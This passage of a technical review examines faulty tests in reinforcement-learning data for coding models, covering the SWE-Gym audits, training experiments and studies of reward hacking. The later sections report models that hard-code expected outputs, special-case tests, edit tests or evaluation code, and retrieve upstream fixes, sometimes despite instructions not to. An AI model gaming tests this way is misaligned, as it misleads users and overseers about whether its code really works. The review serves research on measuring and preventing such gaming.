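Even when the tests are right, partial credit gives almost the full reward to a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on one rare case, and training reinforces that program if nothing in its group does better. Wu and colleagues prefer partial credit because it gives the model more frequent feedback and speeds up learning. Reinforcement learning raised their 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.2% to 67.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 59.1% to 63.4% on a newer one. The model can evidently learn from tests with some wrong outputs, but measuring how much those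 errors reduced the gains would require a matching run on corrected tests.

The 66% figure is almost certainly too high, because the errors are not independent. If the solutions used for voting had independent errors, doubling their number should remove most of the wrong expected outputs, but going from four solutions to 16 only raised the accuracy of those outputs from 94.4% to 95.1%. The solutions evidently implement the same wrong interpretation of some problems, which is likely to make many of a problem's tests wrong.

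Another measurement by Wu and colleagues allows a rough correction. After the vote, they selected the best solution to each problem and ran it on the true tests. With eight candidates, the selected solutions passed 92.15% of the tests on average. They passed every test on 85% of the problems and failed about half of the tests on the other 15%. If test failures were independent, the solutions would have passed every test on only about 20% of the problems. If wrong expected outputs cluster by problem to the same degree as these failures, they affect about 10% of problems, not 66%.

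A manual check of 150 of the invented problems found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of them, a similar share. Nearly all of these errors occurred because the problem asked for a function and didn't specify any printed output, so the stored answer was empty. Wu and colleagues added a filter for this pattern.

The 5.27% estimate is uncertain. In a second comparison on 500 TACO problems, four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output for 89.9% of tests, compared with 94.4% in the first comparison. Replacing two of the four with solutions from a Qwen model raised the share to 92.6%, presumably because different models share fewer mistakes.

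When faulty tests cluster in a few problems, fewer problems are affected, but partial credit helps less on each one. If half of a problem's expected outputs are wrong, a correct program passes only half of the tests, while a program based on the common misunderstanding can pass all of them.

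## Hidden tests in repository repair tasks

Contest authors write problems for automatic judging, so the problem statement normally specifies which outputs are correct. A GitHub issue instead tells a project's maintainers about a bug or missing feature and often leaves the details of the fix to them. When a training task uses an issue as its specification, its tests may depend on decisions that the maintainers made later and never added to the issue.

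### How the tests of a fix become a reward

Developers propose changes on GitHub as pull requests, which often contain both a fix and new tests for it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a pipeline that turns an accepted pull request into a task. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests, returns the project to its earlier state, and checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the fix.

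Whoever wrote the hidden tests already had the fix, so a test can call anything the fix happens to contain. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test usually guards one particular change against later breakage, and that its writer did not design it to tell right solutions from wrong ones. For example, the test for dvc-3490, the DVC task from the first section, relies on a private method and flag, which are meant only for internal use.

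A pull request can also include changes beyond those requested in the issue. One task, moto-5137, comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests require a second function to do so too.

Human screening misses many such tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, although three engineers had reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken.

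### Auditing SWE-Gym one assertion at a time

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed audit of a training collection so far. They examined SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks introduced in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). Removing duplicates and tasks that would not run left 2,265, and further screening left 2,001, whose tests they judged in full.

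They used two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and judged each assertion separately. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as a comparison of an output with an expected value. The audit looked only at the tests that fail on the original code, and it worked as follows:

1. Each model reads the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the related code, then rates whether any assertion could reject a correct fix. It does not see how often another model has solved the task.
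2. If both models find no such assertion, the task is cleared without further checks.
3. Otherwise, each model works as a coding agent and writes a "witness", a fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference in the suspicious detail. It then runs the tests on the witness.
4. If both models were confident that an assertion was at fault, each judges its own witness. If they disagreed or were unsure, each also reviews the other's witness, and they debate once.

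A task receives a false-negative verdict when a witness fails a suspicious assertion even though the model that produced the witness rated it a reasonable reading of the issue. The debates affected 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them. In the end, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) received a false-negative verdict.

| Evidence for the verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both models' witnesses fail the same test | 810 |
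| Both models agree after review and debate | 85 |
| Both models agree on other evidence | 68 |
| Only one model upholds the verdict | 128 |

About half of the verdicts involve behaviour not requested in the issue. Unstated interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of them, and one verdict can have several causes.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Running the tests proves that they reject a particular witness, but whether the witness should pass is still a model's judgement. For the 810 tasks in the table's first row, each model judged only its own witness. If both models overestimate how much an issue leaves open, the procedure cannot detect the error.

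The witnesses look like serious attempts. Of those that Zhang and colleagues ran, 98.3% passed every test of existing behaviour, and 92.1% also passed every new test that contained no suspicious assertion. Most therefore differed little from an accepted fix except in the disputed detail.

Some disputes have no clear answer. A task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, concerns a function that adds an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The issue reports the problem for arrays, but it also names the underlying cause and illustrates it with a plain integer. The test covers both. One model's assessment was that integers go beyond the issue, while the other's was that a fix that leaves integers broken does not resolve it. Zhang and colleagues recorded the verdict as contested and removed the task after trying to repair it.

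Two members of the team also checked a sample without seeing the audit's verdicts. For each assertion, they decided whether the issue or the code determined what it checked. Both considered 33 of the 45 suspicious assertions undetermined. Among 30 comparison assertions that the audit had not flagged, one reviewer found three undetermined and the other found one. The 33 included all 8 suspicious assertions from tasks that the base model had never solved, but only 25 of 37 (68%) from tasks that it sometimes solved. With so few items, the true share for the second group could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

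Independent human labels show the same weakness. Annotators for PAIChecker, a project on mismatches between issues and pull requests, had marked 726 of the tasks as having tests or fixes that go beyond the issue. The audit gave 82% of these a false-negative verdict, compared with 37% of the tasks they had not marked. Among sometimes-solved tasks, the figures were 46% and 25%. Some disagreement is expected because the annotators labelled whole tasks without judging each assertion.

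The audit seems to miss few errors of the type it looks for. When Zhang and colleagues sent 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full procedure, one received a confirmed verdict and one a contested verdict.

A single model rating per task might work nearly as well as the full audit, which cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, and would be much cheaper. Claude's initial rating matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, before either model had run a witness. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks selected by a single rating works equally well.

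### Telling hard tasks from mislabelled ones

Training recipes often drop tasks that the model never solves, on the assumption that they are too hard. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, eight times on each task. They call a task flawed if it has a false-negative verdict and they removed it instead of repairing it. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 57 of the 77 that the model never solved (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 of the 435 that it solved at least once (20%).

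The difference survives several changes of definition:

| What counts as a faulty task | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 74% | 20% |
| Only verdicts that both models confirmed | 68% | 13% |
| Flawed tasks and tasks repaired later | 83% | 28% |
| PAIChecker's human labels, in the wider pool | 61% | 21% |

The contrast also holds among tasks with the same number of new tests, so it does not arise just because tasks with more tests are harder and more likely to include a bad test.

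Eight failures are weak evidence that an individual task is flawed, since a model that succeeds one time in ten often fails all eight attempts. In the wider pool, Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks 16 more attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those that the model now solved at least once. A task can therefore be flawed even if the model occasionally solves it.

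Supplying the missing information is a more direct test. If a task is hard because the bug is difficult to find, giving the model the exact wording of an error message should make little difference. On 154 tasks whose issues the team repaired, the number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on average. On 92 unchanged tasks that the team remeasured, the average did not change. Part of the rise may come from hints in the added text, and the acceptance checks removed some repaired tasks on which the model kept failing. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the verdicts were mostly wrong.

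Failed attempts can also suggest that a test is faulty, if many of them fail only on the same unrequested detail. When Zhang and colleagues trained on moto-5137, 30 of 40 attempts failed only the test of the second function, which does not appear in the issue. A pass rate of zero does not show this pattern.

### Which errors reach the update

A group of rollouts changes the policy only if its rewards differ, so a faulty test matters most when some programs pass it and others fail. Zhang and colleagues studied this effect in three training runs on the 512 original tasks. Of the 3,840 groups of eight rollouts, 2,365 produced a gradient.

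| | Share of tasks | Groups with a gradient | Share of all such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, never solved | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Flawed, sometimes solved | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |

Only about one in 20 groups on the never-solved flawed tasks produced a gradient, compared with nearly three in four on the sometimes-solved ones, so the never-solved tasks mostly wasted computation. Never-solved tasks in the audited training set earned an average reward of 7.6% during training, against 0.8% for the flawed ones, so the model's initial weakness does not fully explain the lack of progress on the flawed tasks.

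A flawed task that almost never yields a reward can still produce a misleading gradient. In moto-5137, four of five groups had no successes. In the fifth, the only rewarded program was the only one that also changed the second function, so the update favoured doing more than the issue required.

The 19.5% figure depends on the audit's verdicts for sometimes-solved tasks, which the human checks supported least. Counting only verdicts that both models confirmed lowers it to 12.2%. Multiplying 19.5% by 68%, the share of assertions that both human checkers upheld, gives about 13%. The share of the training signal that comes from tasks with faulty tests may therefore be closer to an eighth than a fifth.

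To find out how many groups on such tasks contain a misjudged program, Zhang and colleagues removed the suspicious assertions and reran the rejected programs. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. On those tasks, 153 of 515 rejected programs (30%) passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with a gradient contained at least one of them. If the same proportion held for all 461 groups, about a tenth of all the groups that updated the policy would have contained a program penalized only because of a suspicious assertion. However, the 20 tasks may not be typical, and a program that passes the remaining tests can still be wrong.

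The test for the pandas task from the first section requires the project's exact wording for a warning. In one group, all eight programs added a warning, and two reproduced the project's sentence and passed. Four others failed only the test that checks the wording, so GRPO made them less likely, as it did any program that was actually broken. Across six such groups, eight programs passed and 15 failed only this test. Of those 15, 11 passed once the team dropped the check on the message.

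Filtering out never-solved tasks removes 40% of the flawed tasks, but those tasks supply only 4% of the flawed-task groups that produce a gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones, groups with no successes fell from 20.7% to 8.3% of the total, but flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups that updated the policy. DAPO's rule of discarding groups with equal rewards also fails to remove flawed tasks that are sometimes solved.

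Such filters save computation. In the pool from which the team drew its sample, 54% of tasks were never solved and 71% of those were flawed, so untargeted training would use more than a third of its rollouts on tasks from which the model learns almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy was about the same whether they retired tasks after three consecutive groups without a success (53.2%) or kept them (53.9%), as one would expect if the retired tasks had neither helped nor hurt training much.

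### Training on audited tasks

To measure the effect on learning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks. The original set used unchanged issues and tests. The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified, the 1,087 tasks that remained after the audit. Both contained 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks. The untrained model passed 48.3% of attempts on the original set and 49.8% on the audited one. A third set replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with easier ones, which raised the untrained model's pass rate to 56.8%. The fourth, discussed below, added stricter tests to the audited set.

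Every set had three runs of 80 steps. The team used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repository tasks that human reviewers had screened, to choose the best checkpoint of each run. They then tested those checkpoints on 397 of the benchmark's other tasks and on the second version of SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the standard deviation across runs.

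| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited, with stricter tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 2.2 |

Runs on the audited set gained 2.4 points more than runs on the original set on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro. With three runs per set, neither difference is conclusive on its own. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% intervals are about −2 to +7 points on both benchmarks. Averaging the two benchmarks gives a difference of about 2.5 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 5. All three audited runs gained more on this average than any of the three original runs,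 which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the sets were equally good.

These intervals reflect variation between runs on one sample of tasks. Another sample from SWE-Gym, another model or a longer run could give a different result.

The pass-rate filter did not produce a similar gain, but its result is even less certain. One of its three runs finished 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, higher than the original set's 1.4. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the filter does harm, and the filter could still have a modest benefit. The audited set leads the filtered one by 3.1 points on average, and by at least 1.6 whichever run is left out.

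More frequent feedback does not explain the audited set's advantage, because the filtered set had the largest share of groups with a gradient (70.8%, compared with 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original) and the highest training reward. Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations, though the runs cannot separate their effects. The audited set had fewer misleading rewards, and the model could eventually learn from its never-solved tasks. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of the audited set's groups with a gradient, compared with 2.6% in the original set.

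Matching the pass rate leaves other differences between the two sets. They share 314 tasks, but the other 198 in each set are different. The median issue has 2,353 characters in the audited set and 2,040 in the other, and the median task in the audited set has one new test instead of two. Clearer or narrower tasks might be better training material even if every verdict were correct in both sets.

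The team had already excluded duplicates, defective pull requests and issues that a model rated as underspecified, so the original set was cleaner than an ordinary collection. Auditing raw data might therefore help more.

On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the sets' averages stayed close for the first 40 steps and then diverged. The original set's average peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited set's average finished at 53.0%. Stopping early would have hidden most of the difference, and choosing the best checkpoint of each run reduces it.

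### Repairing the issue

Removing a faulty task eliminates its bad reward but also discards a real software problem. Zhang and colleagues usually kept the test and added the missing requirement to the issue, unlike the teams that repaired the tests in contest datasets.

In another moto task, moto-4846, the issue reports that deleting a nonexistent permission should raise a particular type of error. The hidden test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." Both models' witnesses raised the right error with a different message and failed. After the team added one sentence giving the message, Qwen3.5-9B went from zero successes in eight attempts to seven.

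The team forbade file paths and private names in the added text so that it would not give away the solution. Two models checked that each new requirement matched a suspicious assertion, and two looked for leaks. The repaired task then had to pass the whole audit again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. Most of the others failed one of the checks on the repair, 32 failed the repeated audit, and for 31 the model could not write a repair.

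For another 471 tasks, the team concluded that no change to the issue could help. Many of the tests for these tasks require a private name or an internal module, like the test in dvc-3490. Adding the private method's name to that issue would make the reward attainable, but part of the task would then be to copy the reference fix.

Even an acceptable repair can reveal part of the solution. In dvc-4005, the issue concerns the program's metrics and plots, but the test calls an internal function directly, so the repair had to name that function. This also told the model where to make its change. Successes rose from zero to seven of eight, as in moto-4846, but here the improvement may be partly because the model had less code to search.

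The training results are weak evidence on whether repairing faulty tasks is better than removing them. Only 42 of the 512 tasks in the audited set had a repaired issue, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks. A direct test would be to train one model with the repaired tasks and another with sound tasks of equal difficulty in their place.

Liu and colleagues rewrote far more issues, 1,233, and used a similar rule to decide which ones. The issue should mention any behaviour the tests check that a user would notice, but the task should be removed if the tests check how the reference fix works internally.

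A task from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, is of the first kind. The original issue is a request not to delete existing files when a script fails, but two of the three new tests check that files are also kept when a template contains an undefined variable. A fix for only the reported case passes one test and receives no reward. The rewritten issue extends the request to every case where the process stops early.

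Liu and colleagues rejected a task from Microsoft Azure's Linux agent. The reported issue is that the help text omits an option. A fix that adds the option to the printed text still fails, because the test requires the function to return the text as a string. The researchers did not have a second model review their rewrites for leaks, so some may contain more of the solution than intended.

### Evidence from two other training filters

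In June 2026, the Qwen Team reported better training after filtering tasks by quality. Its *Verification Horizon* describes a language-model judge that explores each task's code and can run commands to check whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them.

The team compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. In the configuration that was best at judging whether tests match the instructions, the judge scored 81% on that question and 91% on whether the instructions were clear. Judging whether tests fit a task is evidently harder than judging whether its instructions make sense. The judge was better at assessing the tests when it could see the reference fix.

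The judge also rated never-solved tasks as low quality much more often in a different collection, SWE-rebench, with an internal Qwen3-Turbo model. This supports the main pattern in SWE-Gym, but the label is broader. A task can count as low quality because its instructions are vague, its tests reject correct fixes, or its tests accept wrong ones.

An internal Qwen-Turbo model that the Qwen Team trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents these results as training curves, and outsiders cannot retrain the model, so it is hard to judge how much the results would vary between runs. Filtering probably also made the tasks easier, because it removed a larger share of the never-solved tasks than of the others. Without a comparison set of equal difficulty, we cannot tell whether the gain came from correct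 rewards, from more groups that produce a gradient, or from both.

In a larger comparison in October 2026, Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 tasks from three collections and kept 17,861 after running the tests on the original and fixed code. To check a task's tests, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes, which the tests should reject, and correct fixes that differ from the reference, which the tests should accept. The table shows three of the model's verdicts as shares of the tasks it judged.

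| Collection | Tests too strict | Tests too loose | Issue rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 8% | 28% | 9% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 23% | 22% | 9% |
| Scale-SWE | 18% | 36% | 5% |
| All three | 18% | 30% | 7% |

Tests that were too strict and issues that needed rewriting together affected about a quarter of the tasks, less than half the 55% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. The two studies used different task collections and different methods. Liu and colleagues gave each task one main verdict, so a test suite that was both too loose and too strict appears only once. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models examine every assertion, and one confirmed fault was enough for a verdict. Neither percentage should serve as a general false-negative rate for repository tasks. Both also measure the share of tasks with a test that can reject a correct fix, not the share of correct fixes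 that the tests reject.

Models wrote the issues in Scale-SWE from the tests. As one would expect, it needed the fewest rewrites, but 18% of its tasks still had tests that were too strict. Even when an issue describes what the tests check, the tests may reject a correct solution.

Liu and colleagues trained one model on 7,500 tasks that the judge had accepted and another on 7,500 tasks, almost all of which it had rejected. The model trained on the accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared. By step 250, it had also succeeded in all eight attempts in a group on 35.3% of its tasks, compared with 23.8% for the other model.

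This contrast is stronger than the one a developer would normally face, because an unfiltered collection contains good tasks as well as bad ones. It is also weak evidence about false negatives in particular, since about half of the rejected tasks had tests that were too loose. Liu and colleagues did not match the sets for difficulty, and most of their comparisons have one run per setting. In their other experiments, they treat differences below about two points as normal variation between runs.

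The benefit looks smaller in their main training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on unrepaired R2E-Gym tasks improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while a run on the accepted tasks from all three collections reached 65.0%. Both models scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-bench Pro. On the second version, the model trained on unrepaired tasks scored 60.5% and the other scored 59.7%. The two runs differed in several other settings, so this is not a controlled test of the audit. The first run does show that a small model can learn a great deal from a collection with known faults, though R2E-Gym had the fewest overly strict tests of the three.

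Liu and colleagues also tried tightening loose tests. On 4,889 tasks, they trained one model with the original tests and another with stricter ones. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. Zhang and colleagues added stricter tests to 143 of their 512 audited tasks and found no detectable effect, even though they had confirmed that 26% of the passing patches on the audited set were wrong. The two results need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, and their tasks had not been chosen for having loose tests.

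Stricter tests can create new false negatives, and the two teams tried to prevent this in different ways. Liu and colleagues told the model writing the tests to require only what followed from the issue or the project's established behaviour, then checked that the reference fix still passed. As described in the first section, that check is weak because it tries only one correct program. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it also accepted every other passing patch that they had not confirmed as wrong. This left many wrong patches uncaught, but it made the new tests less likely to reject a correct fix that differs from the reference.

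## Whether models learn the tests instead of the specification

When a test rejects some correct programs, a model can still earn the reward in three ways. It can write a valid program that the test accepts, guess or recall a detail that the task never states, or write code that passes the test but violates the specification. The first two ways produce correct programs, but the third also produces a false positive, because the test rewards an incorrect program while rejecting correct ones.

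### One error message, three responses

Aggarwal and Hu study over-specified tests in benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give the example of an issue that asks for a clear error when a user exports to an unknown format. The test tries the format `xls` and requires the message "Unsupported format: 'xls'", but the issue gives no wording. A policy might write any of these lines:

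```python
# Correct, rejected
raise ValueError(f"Unknown export format: {fmt}")

# Correct, accepted
raise ValueError(f"Unsupported format: {fmt!r}")

# Wrong, accepted
raise ValueError("Unsupported format: 'xls'")
```

The last line always names `xls`, so a user who mistypes another format gets a misleading error. The code passes because the test tries only one format.

A policy can come to write the second line in two ways. It may already use both wordings sometimes, and GRPO then makes the accepted one more common. The arithmetic models described earlier changed in a similar way when they dropped a rejected formatting mark or switched from English to Chinese. Alternatively, the policy may rarely use the accepted wording on its own, but find a similar message elsewhere in the repository or have memorized the project's later code. Both routes produce the same program, so readers can't tell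 from the code alone which one the policy took.

The test gives the second and third lines the same reward, so it doesn't favour hard-coding over a legitimate match. A test with a wrong expected output does favour hard-coding. If the test required a message about `csv` after trying `xls`, for example, only code that violates the specification could pass. Suppose 1% of rollouts special-case the test by recognizing its input and returning the expected answer. About 8% of groups of eight would then contain at least one such rollout, and GRPO would reinforce it. In theory, tests that no correct program can pass are therefore the most likely to teach special-casing, provided the policy can discover what they require.

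### What the policy can see

| What the policy can see | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Only the statement | Writing one of several valid programs, with the reward favouring the accepted one |
| The repository | Inferring names, wording or behaviour from similar code |
| Remembered upstream code | Reproducing details that nothing in the task reveals |
| The tests | Copying a required detail, or fitting the code to the tests' inputs |
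| Feedback from earlier attempts | The same over several tries, if the feedback shows what failed |

Zhang and colleagues hid the tests during training, and each task came up 2.5 times per run on average, with eight rollouts each time, for an average of 20 rollouts per task. If the policy used the required wording in 1% of rollouts, it would have about an 18% chance of being rewarded for it at least once in 20 rollouts. The policy therefore has little opportunity to learn a detail that matters for only one task. Deliberate special-casing would be harder still, since the policy would have to guess or remember the hidden inputs.

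### Guessing and remembering hidden details

Some models produce details that they could hardly have guessed. The pandas test discussed earlier requires a 27-word warning that the issue doesn't contain, yet Qwen3.5-9B passed it in two of eight attempts before Zhang and colleagues began training. The model may have adapted a similar message from the repository or remembered the project's later code, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which. When GRPO then rewarded the exact warning, it reinforced something the model could already do.

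OpenAI has more direct evidence of recall. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI concludes that models trained on the problems are more likely to pass under-specified tests. Code written from memory can be correct, but passing this way is weak evidence of how the model would do on a private project.

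Most leading agents still miss many of these details. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge the tests of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and both models considered 117 tasks over-specified. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of those tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the suspicious requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches, and 61% passed.

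Part of that increase comes simply from weaker tests. When the same model had to loosen tests that neither judge had questioned, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference still suggests that many agents write reasonable fixes but fail on an unstated detail. If training had taught them to anticipate hidden tests in general, they should have failed this way less often.

### When matching a detail is good engineering

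Matching an unstated detail may just be good programming, since programmers are expected to follow the conventions of the project they work on. If functions near the export code already use messages of the form "Unsupported encoding: 'abc'", the second line in the example is better than the first, and a test that requires it is arguably fair. Aggarwal and Hu count a test as reasonably specified when it adds only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type or an existing pattern.

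This argument can even apply to details missing from the repository, such as the exact error message in moto-4846. Since moto imitates Amazon's services, its messages should presumably match Amazon's. An engineer would look up the real message, and a model that has memorized it helps moto imitate Amazon correctly. Zhang and colleagues still have a good reason to call the test faulty, because a model that hasn't memorized the message can earn the reward only by guessing.

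But a test sometimes penalizes code that follows the convention of the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django issue about a date-selection widget that crashes when the year is too large. For other invalid dates, the widget returns the values the user submitted, so a fix could sensibly do the same. The test requires the string "0-0-0", so it rejects that fix. If this were a training task, the reward would push the model away from the convention.

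It can also be hard to tell whether the existing code settles a detail. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not see the repositories, so they may have flagged some requirements that a programmer would infer. They flagged four of the 94 tasks that human annotators had cleared and at least 90% of the top submissions had solved. They objected to requirements such as an exact error message and a fixed order for a list. The agents may have agreed on these choices because the code suggested them, because they share habits, or because they remember the same source.

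Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the missing details with and without access to the repository, then comparing models by release date. Another test could change the convention in a copy of the repository. A model that infers the detail from the repository should follow the change, while one that recalls the upstream code would tend to keep the old version.

### What models do when tests contradict the task

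*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures the third response by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. The "one-off" version changes one expected output. The "conflicting" version adds a second check that contradicts an existing one, so no straightforward program can pass both. Both versions cover 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

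Agents could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback on up to ten submissions. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

The 76% may overstate how often GPT-5 violated the specification. Zhong and colleagues validated each altered SWE-bench test by checking that the original fix and an empty patch both failed it. But if the altered value was a detail the issue left open, such as the wording of a message, code that matched the new value would still meet the specification. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that such details are common in this benchmark. The conflicting version largely avoids this problem, so the 54% figure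 is more reliable.

The rates varied greatly with the instructions and with what the agents could see or do. The table shows GPT-5's results on conflicting tests.

| Change to the set-up | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

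On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time even when the prompt did not ask them to pass every test, only to implement the specification without modifying the tests. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on SWE-bench to almost zero, though it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but they could still special-case them. Repeated submissions had a smaller effect, raising the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% on average across all the models.

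On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which a training system can prevent by restoring them before scoring. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and on the one-off tasks they mostly special-cased the tests. Cheating was more common on tasks that were easier in their original form, so models don't seem to cheat mainly because they can't solve the real problem.

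It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model passed an altered test deliberately. In one Django task, Claude Opus 4.1 prioritized an outdated option, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether the model was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task. Programmers often treat existing tests as evidence of what the code should do, and a model may do the same even when its instructions say otherwise.

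### Evidence from developers' own models

These were 2025 models, and developers have since reported somewhat lower rates on similar tests. They publish such results in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which two models cheated on impossible coding problems:

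| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 problems, so the decimals may make the differences look more certain than they are. The rates also combine special-casing with any other kind of cheating.

The results in earlier cards are hard to compare with these. About three months after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) corrected the card's figures for its "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". According to Zhong and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored its impossible tasks.

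The Qwen Team's *Verification Horizon* uses an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in a Qwen-Turbo model's rollouts on training tasks. The model passed the tests 59.99% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
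| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving solution material | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

The overall pass rate includes the rollouts that overfitted to visible tests. The other 70% of rollouts must have passed about 63.6% of the time, so the gap between the two groups is about 12 percentage points.

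This gap doesn't show that overfitting made the model less likely to pass, because the model may have overfitted mainly on difficult tasks. If its pass rate on those tasks would otherwise have been 40%, then 51.62% would be an improvement. The relevant comparison for GRPO is between overfitted attempts and other attempts at the same task. The table in *The Verification Horizon* doesn't provide this comparison because it averages over tasks.

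Retrieving solution material has the clearest positive association with passing. A model that finds the upstream fix also finds any private names or exact messages that the hidden tests require. Retrieval could therefore help most on over-specified tasks, but it would also help on tasks with accurate tests.

### Whether false negatives cause the behaviour

These measurements don't show where the behaviour came from. A model could learn to put tests first even if every test in its training was correct, because passing the tests and following the specification would earn the same reward, and nothing would teach the model which to prefer when they conflict. GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% under stricter instructions suggests that much of its behaviour on those problems depended on how it interpreted the request.

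Code can also overfit to tests without any training. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) point out that some repair systems generate tests from an issue and then revise the code and tests together. The resulting code can pass those tests but miss important cases.

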